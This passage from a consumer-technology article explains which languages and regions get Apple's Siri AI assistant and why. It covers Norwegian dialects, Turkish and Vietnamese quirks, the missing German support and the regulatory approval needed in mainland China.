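If the act takes effect in Norway before Apple and the European Commission reach an agreement, Apple will have to choose between giving rivals the access it has refused them in the EU and taking Siri AI away from people who already use it. Withdrawing the feature would probably cause more anger than never launching it.

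Norwegians may also lose Siri AI when they cross into Sweden, as many do to shop in Strömstad. They would keep it under the rule Apple used for its first AI features in 2024, because their accounts are Norwegian. But under the stricter rule that testers of Siri AI described in June, it would stop working on their iPhones until they returned to Norway.

Norwegian is harder for software than you might expect of a language with so few speakers. It has two official written forms, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk, and Apple does not specify in its lists which one it means. Most Norwegians also speak their local dialect everywhere, including at work and on television. The word for "I" is *jeg* in Oslo, *eg* in Bergen and *æ* in Tromsø, and Siri AI has to recognise all three.

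Times are another risk. *Halv tre*, literally "half three", means 2:30 in Norwegian, but "half three" means 3:30 in British English. An assistant that translated the phrase word for word would send the user to a meeting an hour late.

### Turkish in Turkey and in the EU

Turkey, which has about 85 million people, is outside the EU, so compatible iPhones there should get Siri AI in Turkish as soon as Apple releases it. However, high taxes make iPhones unusually expensive there, and many owners probably keep older models that can't run Siri AI.

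Turkish is the only one of the four languages with many speakers in the EU, especially in Germany. A Turkish speaker in Berlin should be able to use the new version on a Mac, but not on an iPhone. The same applies to Turkish speakers in Cyprus, an EU member where Turkish is an official language.

Turkish spelling has long caused faults in software designed for English. The alphabet has two versions of the letter *i*, one with a dot and one without, and the capital of the dotless one looks like an English *I*. Software that follows English rules lowercases the name Işık to *işık* instead of *ışık*, so a search for the contact may fail. Apple has sold phones in Turkey for many years and has presumably solved this in its own apps, but a developer connecting an app to Siri for the first time could still make the mistake.

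### Vietnamese

Vietnam has about 100 million people, making it the largest of the four markets. More than a million people in the United States also speak Vietnamese at home. Those who also speak English have been able to use Siri AI since September, but many older speakers have not.

Vietnamese uses tones to distinguish words, and southern speakers pronounce two of the six tones alike. Siri AI therefore has to rely on context more often in Ho Chi Minh City than in Hanoi.

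Text messages present a similar problem because people often leave out the accent marks. *Toi ban* could stand for *tôi bận*, "I'm busy", or *tôi bán*, "I sell". A person reading it in reply to a dinner invitation would know it means "I'm busy", and Siri AI has to infer the same if the user asks who is coming.

When Siri AI writes a message in Vietnamese, it also has to choose words for "I" and "you" that fit the ages and relationship of the two people. A woman writing to a slightly older female colleague would normally call her *chị*, "older sister", and herself *em*, "younger sibling". The method Apple uses to match the user's tone in Japanese should also help here.

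### What else Siri AI gains in 27.3

The test versions of 27.3 also let Siri AI do more in 15 of Apple's apps. According to Sina, it can delete files the user hasn't opened for a certain time, unsubscribe from a mailing list, schedule a text message and close duplicate tabs in Safari. It can also answer questions using the full contents of a web page, according to Blake, and questions about the user's health data, according to Schwarzenbach. Siri AI also comes to the HomePod mini 2, a small speaker, but at first only in English and in selected countries. *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) reports that developers can begin connecting their own apps to the assistant, although this part is still a preview.

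That preview may matter more to speakers of the four languages than the new actions in Apple's apps. Many people in Taiwan message each other on LINE, in Vietnam on Zalo, and in Turkey and Hong Kong on WhatsApp. Until those apps work fully with Siri AI, it will miss much of what their users write to each other, even in languages it supports.

Daily limits could also be a problem for new users. Van Genabith reports that some testers of 27.3 reached their limit after only a few fairly simple requests. People in Norway, Turkey, Vietnam, Taiwan and Hong Kong should be able to raise the limit with a larger iCloud+ plan, since Apple has not ruled that out in any of these places.

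## German and five other languages without a date

Apple Intelligence works in 16 languages. Siri AI works in six of them, and Apple has promised four more by the end of 2026. It has given no date for the other six, which include German.

| Status in Siri AI | Languages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Available | English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | 6 |
| Promised by the end of 2026 | Norwegian, Traditional Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese | 4 |
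| No date | German, Danish, Dutch, Italian, Swedish, Simplified Chinese | 6 |
| All Apple Intelligence languages | | 16 |

In the October announcement that MacDailyNews reproduces, Apple lists the last six as Apple Intelligence languages but does not say when Siri AI will support them. It does not appear to have given a date since. mobiFlip's *Apple* (2026) expects iOS 27.3, due in mid-December with the four promised languages, to be the last major update of the year, so the last six will almost certainly have to wait until 2027. Polish and Hindi are further behind, because Apple Intelligence does not support them.

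### German

German is the most surprising omission. According to Rechsteiner's *Siri AI lernt neue Sprachen* (2026), German has about 25 times as many speakers as Norwegian. Apple Intelligence also gained German earlier, in spring 2025, while Norwegian and Vietnamese followed that autumn with iOS 26.1 (MacRumors, *iOS 26.1 Adds New Apple Intelligence Languages and Expands AirPods Live Translation*).

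Apple seems to have told the German-speaking press almost nothing about the delay. In mid-September, Rechsteiner wrote in *«Siri AI» in der Schweiz nutzen* (2026) that Apple had announced no date for German. Nicolas of the German site ifun.de reported the same the day after the October release, and mobiFlip's *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026) noted that German was also missing from the year-end list. By November 8, Oliver Schwuchow of mobiFlip had complained that Apple would say only that it was working constructively with the EU. That statement is about access in the EU, not German.

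Schwuchow expects Siri AI to reach Germany in March 2027, but this forecast combines two separate conditions. Apple has to settle its dispute with the European Commission before it releases Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, and it has to add German. If Apple only settles the dispute, an iPhone in Germany or Austria will run Siri AI in English or French but not in German. If it only adds German, the language will work on Macs in the EU and on iPhones in Switzerland.

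### A Mac in Munich

Jonas lives in Munich and has a MacBook Air with an M2 chip and an iPhone 16, both set to German. The Mac can run Siri AI because the EU's interoperability duty does not cover macOS. It already has Apple's new photo editing and the additions to Safari and Mail in German. But if Jonas asks when his flight leaves on Friday, he gets the older Siri.

To get Siri AI, Jonas has to set both macOS and Siri to a supported language, such as English. He may also have to join a waiting list, as Swiss users did in September. After that, he can probably ask Siri questions in German, such as *Wann geht am Freitag mein Flug?* Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI auf dem Mac*, tried this with a test version in August and got German answers to both spoken and typed questions.

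Apple does not list German as a supported language, so he can't count on this continuing to work. The Mac's menus also change to English, although macOS lets him set individual apps back to German.

The iPhone is a bigger problem. Nicolas found that changing Siri's language on the Mac also changed it on the iPhone, even with Siri's iCloud syncing turned off. Jonas's iPhone can't run Siri AI, so he would have the older Siri in English, which probably wouldn't understand *Stell den Wecker auf sieben* ("Set the alarm for seven"). If he changes the phone back to German, the Mac may also switch to German and lose Siri AI. Apple may have fixed this since August.

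### Two iPhones in Switzerland

Switzerland is outside the EU, and Swissinfo's *Swiss iPhone users to get access to Siri AI* (2026) reported in June that iPhone owners there would get the assistant. The relevant limit for them is which languages Siri AI supports.

Camille and Reto work together in Biel, where people speak both French and German, and each has an iPhone 16 with iOS 27.2. Camille's phone is in French, so since October 26 she has been able to ask Siri AI which train a friend suggested in a message. Reto still has the older Siri because his phone is in German.

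Reto could switch his phone and Siri to French or English and type his requests in German. Rechsteiner reported in November that Siri AI understood typed German and had begun to answer in German. He did not mention spoken German, so Reto should test that before relying on it in the car. A colleague from Lugano whose phone is in Italian would also have to switch, because Siri AI doesn't support Italian.

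Even with official support for German, Reto might still have problems. Most German-speaking Swiss talk to each other in dialect, and many write text messages in it too. *Chunsch hüt zum Znacht?* means "Are you coming to dinner tonight?" *Znacht* is the evening meal, but software that supports only standard German might recognise just the word *Nacht*, "night", and miss the reference to a meal.

### Danish, Dutch, Italian and Swedish

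These four languages have even fewer speakers outside the EU than German does.

| Language | Main countries in the EU | Main places outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | Italy | Southern Switzerland, San Marino |
| Dutch | Netherlands, Belgium | Suriname, Aruba, Curaçao |
| Swedish | Sweden, Finland | None of any size |
| Danish | Denmark | Greenland, the Faroe Islands |

The largest group in the last column is probably the roughly 700,000 Italian speakers in Switzerland. Greenland and the Faroe Islands belong to the Kingdom of Denmark but not to the EU. Apple's October announcement excludes the EU but doesn't mention such territories, so it is unclear whether iPhones there can run Siri AI even in English.

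The Mac is the only Apple computer or phone on which most speakers of these languages can use Siri AI at home, and they have to set it to another language. Siri AI understands typed German and may also understand typed Dutch or Swedish, since Apple's models can write in those two languages.

Danes will also have the option of using Norwegian once it arrives, because its main written form is close to Danish. It would be less useful for spoken requests. A Dane says *halvtreds* for fifty and a Norwegian says *femti*, so Siri AI might get the amount wrong when adding a payment to a reminder.

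### Why Apple may have left these languages until later

Apple has not explained the order in which it is adding languages. Rechsteiner writes that many people attribute the absence of German and Italian to the dispute with the EU. On this view, Apple puts off languages whose speakers live mainly where iPhones can't run Siri AI. This is an inference, but the earlier rollout of Apple Intelligence supports it.

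| When Apple Intelligence added them | Added to Siri AI or promised for 2026 | No date |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | German, Italian, Simplified Chinese |
| Autumn 2025 | Norwegian, Traditional Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese | Danish, Dutch, Swedish |

Siri AI is getting its languages in the same order as Apple Intelligence did, but with gaps. The October languages come from the first row and the year-end languages from the second. Apple skipped three languages in each row, and most speakers of each of these six languages live in the EU or mainland China. French, Spanish and Portuguese are also official languages in the EU, but most of their speakers live elsewhere.

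The Nordic languages fit this pattern especially well. Swedish has about twice as many speakers as Norwegian, yet Apple promised only Norwegian, whose speakers live mainly outside the EU.

The explanation works less well for German. A reader commented under Nicolas's October article that German would come only when the EU restriction ended, because every supported language has speakers outside the EU. Another reader replied that German does too. Switzerland has about 5.5 million German speakers, roughly the population of Norway. If Apple were only counting potential iPhone users outside the EU, German would have been about as worthwhile as Norwegian.

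French is awkward for a different reason. Most French speakers live outside the EU, but many of them are in African countries where few people can afford a recent iPhone, so France may well have more French-speaking owners of suitable iPhones than Canada and Switzerland combined. Apple may have considered more than where most users live. Canada, for example, is a large market where French is one of two official languages, so leaving it out would have been hard to justify.

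Apple may have had two practical reasons to leave German until later, though both are speculation. Most potential testers live in Germany and Austria, where they can't run Siri AI on an iPhone, so Apple would get less feedback on everyday use. A German launch would also draw attention to a feature that most German-speaking iPhone owners couldn't have.

*Technical difficulty* is a weaker explanation. Siri AI already answers questions in German, and Apple's models have written German for Apple Intelligence since 2025. German does pose some problems for a voice assistant. In *Ruf Maya morgen nach der Arbeit an* ("Call Maya tomorrow after work"), the verb *anrufen* splits in two, and its prefix *an* moves to the end. But Apple also had to deal with Japanese politeness and Norwegian dialects, which are at least as hard. Good answers in a chat do not prove that German speech recognition and the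 German voice are ready, so unfinished work may be part of the reason, but it is unlikely to explain why all six languages lack a date.

*Market size* explains the order even less well. Germany has the largest economy in the EU, and Italy has about ten times as many people as Norway. If Apple had ranked languages by number of customers, German and Italian would have come before Norwegian.

Apple might also be withholding languages to put pressure on the EU, which Mark Gurman suspects is its motive for the delay on iPhones. But Apple released French, Spanish and Portuguese on Macs in the EU, and this motive would not explain the absence of Simplified Chinese.

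Where the speakers live is therefore the best available explanation, though other factors probably contributed. This explanation will look much stronger if Apple adds German, Italian and Dutch in the same update that brings Siri AI to EU iPhones. If German arrives while those iPhones still have the older Siri, something else probably delayed it.

### Simplified Chinese and the approval Apple needs

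Simplified Chinese is the standard script in mainland China, where Apple withholds Siri AI in every language. An iPhone bought in Shanghai doesn't get Siri AI even if its owner sets it to English. In June, Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) attributed the restriction to regulatory requirements that the company still had to work through.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in the mainland. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a provider has to assess the service's security and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The provider is also responsible for the model's output, including any content that Chinese law bans. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China.

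That regulator registered Apple Intelligence for public use in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (2026). Begeek's *Apple débloque enfin son IA en Chine avec Alibaba et Baidu* (2026) explains that its features had until then been unavailable to Chinese users, although Apple had launched them elsewhere in 2024. To meet China's rules on AI, data and privacy, Apple is using technology from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu instead of its foreign partners, according to alex's *Apple Intelligence 中國版獲批 夥拍阿里巴巴及百度推本地化 AI* (2026).

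Apple announced the mainland version at the end of October. In the headline of *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), 爱范儿 welcomed the announcement but warned that "full-health" Siri AI, a phrase from video games, would have to wait. Developers could try the mainland version a few days later in the first test version of iOS 27.3, and Apple has promised a public release in December.

Users in mainland China will get features that many other countries have had for a year or more. *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists live translation, writing tools, photo clean-up, notification summaries and custom emoji. Siri can pass some requests to Qwen, Alibaba's AI model, which can also answer questions about photos, PDFs and presentations. Users can type to Siri, and it follows a conversation better than before. However, this is still the older Siri with additions, and it lacks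 the separate Siri app and the main abilities of Siri AI.

凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026) reported that Siri AI and Apple's other new AI features were still unavailable in mainland China in the iOS 27.3 release candidate. Users there have to set both the device and Siri to Simplified Chinese or English to get Apple Intelligence.

The July registration evidently wasn't enough for Apple to release Siri AI. Apple has not said what is missing, but Siri AI probably needs further approval. 凤凰网 reports that Apple will bring even the current features to its other platforms only after it has the necessary approvals, which suggests that one registration does not cover everything.

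Siri AI may also be harder to adapt. Apple built its models with Google and runs the most powerful one in Google's data centres, but Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China. For a Chinese version, Apple might have to replace that model and handle requests on servers in the mainland. Connecting the older Siri to Qwen is a much smaller job, because Siri only has to pass on a question and show the answer.

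On November 7, IT Home relayed a claim by a leaker, @itspdfu, that the first test version of iOS 27.3 contained a *feature flag* for Siri AI in mainland China. A feature flag is a switch in the code that turns a function on or off. Developers often add one long before a release and may later remove it, so this is only a hint that Apple is preparing a Chinese version.

### Simplified Chinese outside the mainland

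People in Singapore and many Chinese speakers in Malaysia also use Simplified Chinese. The mainland's rules don't apply in either country, and Apple's October announcement excludes neither.

Mei lives in Singapore and bought her iPhone 16 there. With the phone set to Simplified Chinese, she has Apple Intelligence but the older Siri. If she sets the phone and Siri to English, she should get Siri AI. This is a small change for many Singaporeans, because English is the main language of schools and offices, but it may not suit an older relative who reads only Chinese.

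Once iOS 27.3 is out, Mei could choose Traditional Chinese instead. She would have to read traditional characters, and Siri AI might use Taiwanese vocabulary. A taxi is 德士 in Singapore and 計程車 in Taiwan. If Siri AI doesn't recognize the Singaporean word, it could miss a message from a friend about sharing a taxi to the airport.

Support for Traditional Chinese also makes it unlikely that Simplified Chinese is missing for technical reasons. People in Taiwan and the mainland both speak Mandarin, with different accents and some different words, and software can convert traditional characters to simplified ones fairly reliably. Adapting an assistant that works well in Taiwan for use in Singapore would take some work, but much less than adding an unrelated language. Apple may see little reason to release Simplified Chinese elsewhere before releasing it on the mainland, where most of its users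 would be.

None of these options is likely to help someone who bought an iPhone in mainland China, because Apple's restriction still applies when that iPhone is used abroad.
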